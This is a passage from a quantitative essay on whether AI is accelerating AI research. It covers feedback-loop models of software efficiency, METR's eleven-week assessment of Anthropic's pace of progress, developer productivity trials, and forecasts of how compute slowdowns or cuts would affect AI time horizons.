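Kwa's equation makes it easy to state when the loop accelerates by itself. Let S be software efficiency, g its proportional growth rate and R research output:

```
g = R / S^β
R = X · S^φ
so  g = X · S^(φ − β)
```

As before, β sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves. X is everything from outside the loop, such as hiring and new chips. The new term, φ, is the strength of the feedback. If software efficiency rises by 1%, better AI raises research output by φ%.

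Suppose X is constant and β is 0.5. By the time software efficiency has risen 16-fold, its growth rate has halved if φ is 0.25, stayed the same if φ is 0.5, and doubled if φ is 0.75. Growth therefore speeds up if φ > β. Forecasters often write this condition as r > 1, where r is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all research effort to date. That version assumes AI does all the research and the amount of AI labour grows in proportion to S.

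Feedback below the threshold can still speed up software progress. In Kwa's model, growth in staff and compute multiplies research output by about 2.21 a year until 2029. With β at 0.5 and no feedback, this sustains 2.21^(1/0.5), or 4.9-fold, growth in software efficiency a year. With φ at 0.25, half the threshold, the exponent becomes 1/(0.5 − 0.25) and the sustainable rate is about 24-fold a year, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. So even if a laboratory doubles its pace of software progress and stays at the new pace, that is not enough to conclude that the loop can run by itself.

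### Why chips can stop the loop

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more chips per researcher. The table gives research output when AI multiplies labour and experiment compute stays fixed, assuming labour and compute start out equally important.

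| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, the feedback weakens well before output reaches its limit. Suppose β is 0.3 and AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. φ starts at 0.5, above the threshold. Once labour has grown 2.3-fold, φ has fallen to the threshold of 0.3, and the loop no longer accelerates by itself. Better software might postpone this by letting the same chips run more experiments.

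In their 2025 study of compute bottlenecks, Whitfill and Wu measure the link from labour to research output, and they estimate σ above 1 with one model and below 1 with the other. Applying either result to automated research means assuming that companies' responses to past wages and chip prices still apply when AI multiplies labour tenfold, a larger change than any company's records cover.

Adding workers may also help less than speeding them up by the same factor. Ten researchers can't finish in a day what one would finish in ten days, because some steps depend on the results of earlier steps. Suppose N workers achieve as much as one worker at N^λ times the speed. If λ is 0.5, a hundred copies of an AI researcher achieve as much as one copy working ten times as fast.

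This limit can determine whether the loop is above or below the threshold. More efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher. With Greenblatt's labour exponent, φ is 0.55 if extra copies are as good as extra speed, but 0.275 if λ is 0.5. Kwa's range for β is 0.3 to 1, so a φ of 0.275 is below the threshold across the whole range. But AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous, which would raise φ.

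### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the whole loop is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent 12 August to 29 October at the company, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

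METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include models that Anthropic never released. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document.

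The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, which covers only errors in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

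Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. They also relied on evidence that isn't public.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. A cause of the acceleration must have changed, so an input that grew equally fast before and after October 2025 contributes to progress but not to the acceleration, unless each unit of it began to have a larger effect.

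Training compute is the easiest alternative explanation to check, because Anthropic gave METR figures for each kind of training. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. One unusually large model could still have raised scores once without changing the pace of improvement afterwards. Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more plausible than a single jump.

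Hiring is harder to dismiss, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. But hiring would have had to far exceed its old trend to explain the speedup. If software provides two thirds of the growth in effective compute, it has to improve 2.35 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponent and unchanged compute, Anthropic would need 4.7 times as many researchers as its old hiring trend would have given it, and more if λ is below 1. That trend was already steep, because staff at leading laboratories were doubling or tripling each year.

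Experiment compute is the most disputed rival cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become K times as productive has good reason to give them K times as many chips. In Greenblatt's formula, this gives:

```
K^0.55 · K^0.45 = K
```

Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and chips for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% to AI's direct help and 36% to experiment compute. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule out this split, because laboratories can expand experiments without making their training runs grow faster.

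Tadepalli infers the number of extra chips from what a sensible company would do, which may differ from what Anthropic did. If chips become more expensive as the company buys more, it will add fewer, and AI's direct share will be larger. But by Tadepalli's calculation, that share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because experiment compute may be a mediator, meaning that AI help leads the company to assign more chips to experiments and those chips speed up research. If Anthropic lost its AI help, it would lose both the direct effect and the effect of the added chips, so the relevant share is 80%. If a government capped experiment compute and left the AI in place, the relevant share would be only 36%. But if Anthropic had more chips for some unrelated reason, such as new investment, the 36% would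 not be due to AI, and METR's figure for AI would be too high.

Data on how Anthropic divides its compute would help settle this. Anthropic agreed to a check of how much goes to capabilities and how much to safety, but stopped it before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing measures of compute allocation and of how much research AI performs. Regular figures on experiment compute, going back to before October 2025, would let outsiders test Tadepalli's assumption.

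AI's share of the acceleration also seems to have changed over time. METR judged that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These concern the middle links of the loop, so outsiders can see benchmark scores and a few reports of how fast people work, but have to trust METR on how the two are connected. Even full access might not settle this, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

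### A trend without a control group

METR compared Anthropic with its own past because no company has the same staff, chips and ideas but works without AI. The comparison isolates AI's effect only if analysts know how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR's 80% is a judgement about this. Other developers are a poor control group because they also use AI in their research. If AI had doubled the pace of research at every developer, comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would show no effect.

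The old pace is uncertain too. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025. If its pace then was 20% below normal, the acceleration relative to its normal pace is 1.9 × 0.8, or about 1.5. Analysts can also exaggerate a change if they choose the dividing date because the trend appears to bend there.

The baseline also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's threshold as twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. METR's ratio instead uses the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, so a ratio of 2 might fall short of that threshold. Cotra still thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private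 version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low.

A forecaster who uses METR's result needs to include uncertainty about both the acceleration and AI's share of it. If the overall acceleration is A and AI causes a share s of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1 + s · (A − 1) times as fast:

| Overall acceleration | AI's share 44% | AI's share 80% |
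|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.40 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 | 1.84 | 2.52 |

The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 is close to the 1.72 in the table. Its filtered forecast might look quite different with 1.3.

Anthropic could give each new internal model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month early and use the other half as a partial control group. Both halves would have the same hiring policy and supply of chips, so a consistent difference in their results would come from the model. The comparison would miss discoveries that teams share with each other, and a month may be too short for better research to produce better models.

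### How much faster AI makes people

The first link, from capability to help with tasks, is the easiest to test. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. They took about 20% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

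Because assignment was random, differences in task difficulty are unlikely to explain the slowdown. But the trial tested early-2025 tools on software projects the developers knew unusually well. Applying the result to AI research requires assuming that research code is similar and that coding time limits research. Models have since improved so much that the trial's most useful result today may be how badly the developers judged their own speed.

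METR's follow-up found a speed-up of 1.04- to 1.2-fold. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the true effect was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. Suppose developers' work is split equally between tasks that AI makes three times as fast and tasks that it makes 1.1 times as fast. If they submit only the second kind, the measured speed-up is 1.1, although the average across all their work is 1.6. Randomly assigning AI use among the submitted tasks doesn't correct this, because those tasks don't represent the developers' work as a whole.

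Many developers now also run several AI agents at once. If three one-hour tasks overlap completely, a developer finishes all three in an hour, but timing each task separately gives a total of three hours. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and has tried other methods.

One alternative is to estimate the time saved from records of people working with AI. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using Anthropic's coding agent in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared that with the time people spent. The estimated time saving ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. This measures the first link only for tasks where people chose to use AI. Treating it as the speed-up of a whole job assumes that the model's estimates are right and that people would have done all the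 same tasks without AI.

People using AI probably do some tasks they would have skipped without it. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. Without AI, the engineer might have spent that hour on something else. The speed-up is tenfold, but the gain in useful work may be close to zero. METR (2026) therefore designed a survey with separate questions about speed and value, where value means what the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

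Staff surveys can also cover the second link, because respondents can judge their whole job, but the answers are unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report and criticised its sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished levels of help. METR also cited its own earlier evidence that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were right, it would describe the employees' own work, and they might still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

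### From more code to more research

Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) examined the second link, from help with tasks to research labour, by working out what an eightfold rise would imply for research.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their output depends equally on code and on everything else:

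```
research labour = code^0.5 · other work^0.5
```

If code output rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, research labour rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa's main finding is that this figure hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If the two are fairly strong complements, with a σ of 0.5, research labour rises about 2.7-fold, coding must have become 23 times as fast, and researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it. At a σ of 1.5, research labour rises 2.9-fold, coding is less than six times as fast, and researchers spend more time on it than before.

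Coding and other work cannot be perfect complements under these assumptions. If each unit of other work needed a fixed amount of code, instant coding would at most double the time available for other work, so the amount of useful code could at most double too. Most of an eightfold increase in code would then be wasted.

The argument assumes that new code is as valuable as old code. Kwa notes that in METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by 1.83 to adjust for this reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the gain in research labour to 2.1-fold. If half of the remaining code is also worthless, the gain is only 1.5-fold. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and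 that AI helps only with coding. If AI also helps them plan experiments or read results, the true gain is larger.

### Checking the links against each other

Cotra starts from METR's doubling and works back to the increase in labour it would require. Because software is only one source of capability, it would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the total and AI's part in it, she uses 2 to 3. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4- to 9-fold. She raises this to roughly 10-fold because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. She notes that this is close to the 12-fold figure in the staff polls.

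Her last adjustment might need to be much larger. Suppose β is 0.5, software efficiency used to grow fivefold a year, and it has grown at 2.5 times that pace for six months. Software efficiency is then 3.3 times what it would otherwise have been. Keeping up the pace requires research output to rise by a further factor of 3.3^0.5, which takes 3.3 times as much labour. Multiplying this by the original factor of 2.5² gives a 21-fold rise in labour. If the true rise was nearer 10-fold, then β is lower, experiment compute also grew faster, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

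Working forwards from Kwa's 2.83 with Greenblatt's exponent gives smaller increases, 1.77-fold in research output and about 1.5-fold in overall progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt applies similar reasoning to a claimed fourfold productivity gain from one of Anthropic's models and gets progress about 1.75 times as fast. He thought the fourfold gain very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

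The 1.5 from Kwa's figure is fairly close to the 1.72 that METR's estimates imply for AI alone, and AI may well have become more helpful between spring and October. But the result depends heavily on the labour exponent. Kwa's forecasting model uses values around 0.25, and with that value instead of 0.55, the same 2.83-fold gain makes overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. A laboratory could estimate the exponent by randomly giving some teams extra staff and others extra chips.

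A single year of faster progress can't show whether the feedback loop has passed the threshold. Anthropic's pace would keep rising if it had and eventually settle at a higher level if it hadn't, but the first year would look much the same in both cases. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can keep giving its researchers more chips. If so, the acceleration could continue for a while even with feedback below the threshold, but it would depend on the supply of chips.

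## Forecasting when several structures fit the past

A forecaster may have to estimate what would happen if AI companies had less compute, even when several causal structures fit the record about equally well. Having less compute could mean that growth slows, that it stops, or that companies lose chips they already have. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would slow without any policy, because larger projects take longer. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. OpenAI's compute budget has since roughly tripled in a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI started from, so the slowdown hasn't begun at OpenAI.

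### When compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a simple rule for this case. Their structure has two equations, shown here without constants:

```
H    = F(S · C)
S′/S = E^z / S^β
```

H is the time horizon, S is software efficiency, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. F can be any smooth function. The exponent z is the elasticity of research output with respect to compute. As in Kwa's model, β sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves. The second equation has no term for researchers, so compute alone limits the search for better methods.

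Let γ be the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. Growth rates of multiplied quantities add up, so:

```
growth of H = γ · (growth of C + growth of S)
```

Software efficiency can grow steadily only if E^z and S^β rise equally fast. If S^β rises faster, progress slows until they match, and if E^z rises faster, progress speeds up. Software growth therefore settles at z/β times the growth of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate g, the result is:

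```
growth of H = γ · (1 + z/β) · g
```

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If z/β was fixed, γ must also have been constant, which makes F a power law. If F stays a power law, halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, halves the logarithmic growth rate of the horizon.

The paper's estimate of γ is about 0.454, and its value for z/β, about 0.95, comes from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, the horizon's elasticity with respect to all compute is 0.89, close to the 0.857 in model C. So this is model C with a mechanism added, in which about half of compute's effect comes from training and half from experiments.

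To check the training half, Whitfill and colleagues used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Members of a family differ in compute but share nearly the same methods, so log horizon should rise linearly with log compute, at the same slope in both families. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and fitted 30 data points with one slope and a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for the intercepts (the shared-slope R²).

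The points level off at the top. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters varied with size. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949, and allowing the line to bend raised it to 0.972. The evidence for a power law is decent over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it comes from only two families.

But methods hardly vary within a model family, so this check can't show whether experiment compute drives software progress. The Llama and Qwen results would look the same if software improved independently of compute. In that case, by the paper's estimates, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about a quarter, not a half.

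Leaving out researchers matters more if compute stops growing than if its growth slows mildly. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. In this version, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45%, and if compute stops growing, the horizon still grows by about 15% a year in the long run. Neither the version with labour nor the one without it has an arrow from capability to research labour, so, as Whitfill and colleagues state, neither allows a self-sustaining acceleration driven by software alone.

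The proportional rule also describes the long run, and a freeze takes a while to have its full effect. With E constant, the second equation gives:

```
S(t) = S(0) · (1 + β · r · t)^(1/β)
```

Here r is the growth rate of software at the moment of the freeze. If β is 1 and software was improving 3.5-fold a year, software efficiency still rises sixfold over the next four years, compared with 150-fold on the old trend. If γ is 0.454, the horizon more than doubles in that time, even though the long-run rule implies no growth.

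Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI will complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress needed to reach them falls after the slowdown. If growth drops to half its old rate, a milestone that was one year away when the slowdown began arrives a year late, and one that was five years away arrives five years late. Bending the line lengthens the delays further, so that one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

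The years in the forecast are out of date because it extends a seven-month doubling time, which Kinniment and colleagues now put at about 3.6 months. Under the proportional rule, compute growth would have to have nearly doubled on a logarithmic scale to explain that change, for example from fourfold to about 15-fold a year. Nothing suggests that it did, so the structure probably omits an input that has grown or become more effective since 2025.

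The effect of a freeze also depends on when it starts. In one run of the AI Futures Model, an automated coder arrives in 2030 if there is no freeze. Stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delays it to 2039, but stopping growth at the start of 2029 delays it only to March 2031, because the simulated company has bought most of the chips it needs by 2029.

### When a company loses nine tenths of its compute

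Simulations in 2026 with a modified AI Futures Model covered a harsher case, in which a company loses 90% of the compute it uses for experiments, running AI researchers and training, and its compute then stays at that lower level. Progress is about six times slower in the median run, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. This is relative to a company whose compute also stops growing but isn't cut, so the slowdown relative to business as usual would be larger.

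The model needed modifying because the usual definition of effective compute breaks down after a large cut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's best model embodies 100 units of effective compute and that the company had been adding 100 units a year. After the cut it performs 10 units of training a year, and over the next year its software efficiency doubles. There are three ways to do the accounting:

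| Method | Effective compute a year later |
|---|---|
| Add each new unit of training at the software efficiency of its day | 114 |
| Multiply all training so far by current software efficiency | 220 |
| Divide past training by ten, then add the new training and multiply | 40 |

The figure of 220 is too high because it treats training that finished last year as if it had used methods discovered this year. The company has to train with a new method to benefit from it, and it can now train at only a tenth of the old rate. The figure of 40 is too low because losing chips doesn't erase the model the company already has. Multiplying total past compute by current software therefore understates the slowdown, and cutting the past total overstates it.

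Past data can't show which method is right. If training grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, the sum in the first row is always 56% of the product in the second. Fitting the curve absorbs this constant factor, so both methods describe the same history. The third method differs from the second only if a cut occurs, and the data contain none.

The size of the slowdown follows from two equations. Q is the effective compute in the best model, and u is the amount of training per year. Research compute shrinks in the same proportion as training, so u also appears in the equation for software:

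```
Q′   = S · u
S′/S = u^z / S^β
```

Right after the cut, Q grows a tenth as fast as before. But software keeps improving, so each operation adds more to Q, and growth partly recovers. Growth settles when Q and S grow in a fixed proportion to each other. Let N be the slowdown from then on, comparing the two companies when their models are equally capable.

The proportional growth rate of Q is S · u / Q. In the company with fewer chips this rate is N times lower, while u is ten times lower, so S must be 10/N times as high. The company reaches the same capability later and with better software. Its research effort is lower by a factor of 10^z because it has less compute, and each further improvement is harder by a factor of (10/N)^β because its software is already better. So:

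```
N = 10^z · (10/N)^β
N = 10^((z + β)/(1 + β))
```

If z is 0.5 and β is 1, N is 10^0.75, or about 5.6. The table gives N for other values:

| | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0.25 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| z = 0.5 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| z = 0.75 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 8.7 |

When β is very large, better software can't make up for lost chips and the slowdown approaches tenfold. When β is close to zero, only the loss of research effort remains, and N is 10^z.

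The uncertainty in the simulations came mostly from the current pace of software progress and from z, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers. The value of z probably rises as AI does more of the research, because fewer chips then also mean fewer AI researchers. Using Greenblatt's exponents, and assuming that a hundred copies of an AI are worth a tenfold increase in its speed, z rises from 0.45 to about 0.73 and, at a β of 1, N rises from 5.3 to 7.3. In the simulations, the median N was only about 5 when the cut came two years before the automated coder.

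The model treats all training as one continuous run. Real companies sometimes start again from scratch, which would take much longer with a tenth of the chips, so the model may underestimate the slowdown. It may also overestimate it, because it fixes the split of compute between experiments, AI researchers and training, which a sensible company would change after losing most of its chips. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

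*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* is evidence for a low z. It catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used in the experiments that introduced them. About half of the improvements would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. But the paper leaves out failed experiments, many large-scale tests, and everything discovered inside closed companies or in post-training. The compute used to develop the more demanding improvements also grew 2.5-fold a year, so a cap that would have had little effect in the past could matter later.

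The cut would do harm even if z were low. With a z of only 0.1, the loss of compute would barely affect research, but N would still be about 3.5 at a β of 1, because the company would also have a tenth of the compute for training.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of agreements to pause AI, uses a simpler structure in which the pace of progress at a given capability is proportional to the square root of research compute. A tenfold cut in compute therefore slows progress about 3.2-fold, which matches the formula above with z = 0.5 and β = 0. Gan assumes the square root and describes the numbers as a scenario, so the 3.2-fold figure isn't a separate estimate. Compute in Gan's model doubles every six months. If that growth continued after the cut, the company would regain its old level of compute in 20 months, so a cut without a limit on later growth would mostly just delay progress.

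A company could also keep its chips but use fewer of them for research that makes models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies spend at most 15% of their compute on this research. They roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. In their example of a company today, the share is 64%, so the cap would cut it 4.3-fold. With z at 0.5 and β at 1, the formula gives a threefold slowdown. This is hard to compare with the one-year delay because the company's total compute would keep growing under the cap.

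### Giving each structure a weight

A forecaster who can't choose between structures can give each one a probability, work out the forecast under each, and combine the results:

```
P(outcome) = w₁ · P(outcome | structure 1) + w₂ · P(outcome | structure 2) + …
```

If the horizon starts at 10 hours and compute growth slows to twofold a year, model T gives a horizon of 1,160 hours after four years and model C gives 108. Suppose that each forecast also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.8, and that the forecaster weights the two models equally.

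The combined distribution has two peaks, one near 108 hours and the other near 1,160. The average of the two forecasts is 634 hours and their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 350, but neither is a likely result. The horizon has about a 7% chance of falling between 250 and 500 hours, compared with about 23% for each of the ranges 75 to 150 and 820 to 1,640, which are equally wide on a logarithmic scale. Planning for 350 hours as "the central forecast" therefore means preparing for an outcome that is improbable under both models.

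Averaging dates can be worse. If compute stops growing, T predicts that the horizon will reach 100 hours in just under two years and C predicts that it never will, so there is no average date. The forecaster can still give a probability of reaching 100 hours, which is about 50% by the end of the second or third year and does not rise after that.

The humps depend on which structures are on the list. If the forecaster adds the half-and-half model and gives each of the three a third of the weight, the valley fills in and the distribution becomes a broad plateau. That is reasonable if compute could plausibly account for any share of past growth. But the weights shouldn't depend on how many variants of a model somebody happened to write. Under equal weighting, three variants of C and one T would give C's side 75%. It is safer to divide the weight between the disputed arrows first, then among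 the variants that share an answer.

Past data can't determine the weights for T and C. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probability under one model to its probability under the other. Here that ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same.

Experiments can change the odds, though. The Llama and Qwen results show that more training compute raises the horizon when methods stay the same, which contradicts T if T means that compute has no effect. In the remaining structure closest to T, compute has a direct effect of 0.454 and software improves independently of compute. After four years of twofold compute growth, it gives a horizon of about 330 hours, so the range of median forecasts shrinks from 108–1,160 hours to 108–330 hours. The upper end depends on a slope estimated from two model families, and would be about 500 hours if the true slope were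 0.3.

### Bounds when the weights are guesses

Often nobody can defend one set of weights against another. The forecaster can then report the lowest and highest probability that any structure on the list gives. No choice of weights can produce a number outside that range. For T and C, with the same random error as before:

| Horizon after four years | Under C | Under T | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
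| At least 50 hours | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| At least 500 hours | 0.4% | 93% | 47% |
| At least 2,000 hours | 0% | 17% | 9% |

The bounds are good enough for the 50-hour question for most purposes, and they make it fairly safe to plan on a horizon below 2,000 hours. For 500 hours they are nearly useless. The 47% from equal weights comes from a disagreement that evidence could settle, though it is easy to mistake for the ordinary uncertainty of a coin toss. If the forecaster accepts the Llama and Qwen slope, the upper bound for 500 hours falls from 93% to about 23%.

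The forecast under each structure is worth publishing along with the combined number, because a reader with better evidence about one causal arrow can then reweight the forecasts without rebuilding the models.

Bounds get wider with every odd structure someone adds to the list, so a forecaster needs a reason to include each one. The bounds also don't account for structures missing from the list.

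### Choosing what to measure next

A measurement helps to choose between structures if they predict different results, if the difference is large compared with the measurement error, and if the answer would change the forecast. The effect of training compute is roughly known, so the main open question is how much software progress depends on experiment compute. In the slowdown example, this accounts for the difference between forecasts of 108 and 330 hours. The most direct measurement would be a version of the 40-team coin-flip experiment in which half the teams get a tenth of their usual experiment compute instead of twice as much. Those teams should produce 79% as much as the others if z is 0.1, and 32% as much if z is 0.5.

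Suppose also that the output of similar teams typically differs by a factor of two. The standard error of the comparison is then about 0.095 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and the two predictions are 0.4 apart, or more than four standard errors. If the company instead doubled the compute of half the teams, the predictions would be only about 1.3 standard errors apart. The larger change would distinguish the predictions far better, but a company would be more willing to try the smaller one.

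Outsiders can't run this experiment, but Larsen and Dean's proposal would give them something close. AI companies would log what their chips are doing, sort the work into categories and publish each category's share after an independent audit. If a company then adopted the 15% cap for safety reasons, its research compute would fall sharply for a reason unrelated to how promising its research was. Comparing its pace of progress before and after the cap would be the best available test of these structures, provided the company didn't make other changes at the same time, such as moving its best researchers to safety work.

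The same disclosures would help determine how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra research compute. Tadepalli argues that if much of it did, the case for regulating research compute is stronger.

Comparing countries is probably an easier test, but it can't show how strongly compute affects progress until someone measures how much laboratories copy each other. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. With z at 0.5 and β at 1, a country with a ninth of the compute should progress at about a fifth of the speed, yet Chinese models have stayed roughly seven months behind since 2023. This doesn't refute the formula, because Chinese developers can learn from American models. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, though that figure comes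 from the example's assumptions, not from data. The gap between the countries is therefore consistent with either a weak effect of compute or a strong one that copying hides.

### Structures missing from the list

Making the weights on T and C add up to 1 means assuming that one of them is right. Forecasters have reason to doubt such assumptions, because the biological anchors model left out feedback from AI to research, and a diagram from early 2023 would have left out reasoning models.

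T and C also leave out the arrow from training compute to measured software efficiency. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum summary of the MIT experiments that support this arrow, attributes 91% of the efficiency gain at the 2025 frontier to innovations whose benefits grow with scale. With the arrow included, a slowdown would reduce capability more than the 330-hour structure implies.

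As a precaution, a forecaster can reserve some weight for structures that nobody has listed and give that weight a wide distribution. Suppose the forecaster gives 40% to T, 40% to C and 20% to "something else", with the last distribution centred on 350 hours and a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The chance of at least 500 hours barely changes, from 47% to 46%, but the chance of at least 10,000 hours, or five working years, rises from about 1 in 22,000 to 1.5%. The reserve therefore matters most to anyone worried about extreme outcomes. It has no correct size, but a forecaster can look at how often earlier structures needed a new arrow within a few years. Structures for AI often have, so 20% may well be too low.

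Adding more models to an average helps only if their errors differ. Suppose each model's forecast has an error of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and an error it shares with all the others, with a standard deviation of 0.3:

```
error of the average = √(0.3² + 0.4²/n)
```

The error is 0.5 with one model, 0.36 with four, and still 0.30 with a hundred. As models are added, the forecasts would converge on an answer that is typically off by a factor of two.

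The structures in this section share several assumptions. Gan took the length of the takeoff from the AI Futures Project, so agreement between the two on dates would be weak evidence that the dates are right. In Gan's model, the tenfold-cut formula and the proportional rule, research output follows a fixed power of compute, however large the change. A tenfold cut could do much more damage than any of them implies if experiments below a certain size give misleading results about large models, and less if laboratories under pressure found ways to test ideas with much less compute. A forecaster can test for this kind of error by changing the shared assumption in every model at once and checking how far the combined forecast moves.

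## Testing a causal forecast against what happened

Whether a forecast came out right doesn't show whether its causal structure was sound, because two errors can cancel and a model with a sound structure can still miss. A forecaster learns more by keeping the model and rerunning it after the forecast period with the inputs that actually occurred.

### Splitting the error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster expects research compute to grow 16-fold in two years and thinks the time horizon rises 1% for every 1% rise in compute. The best horizon today is one hour, so the forecast is 16 hours. Two years later the measured horizon is 60 hours, or 3.75 times the forecast. The forecaster then makes one correction at a time:

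| Step | Horizon in hours | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 16 | |
| Put in the actual growth of compute, eightfold | 8 | 0.5 |
| Put in a better estimate of the elasticity, 4/3 | 16 | 2 |
| Actual result on the test tasks used two years ago | 40 | 2.5 |
| Actual result on the revised tasks used now | 60 | 1.5 |

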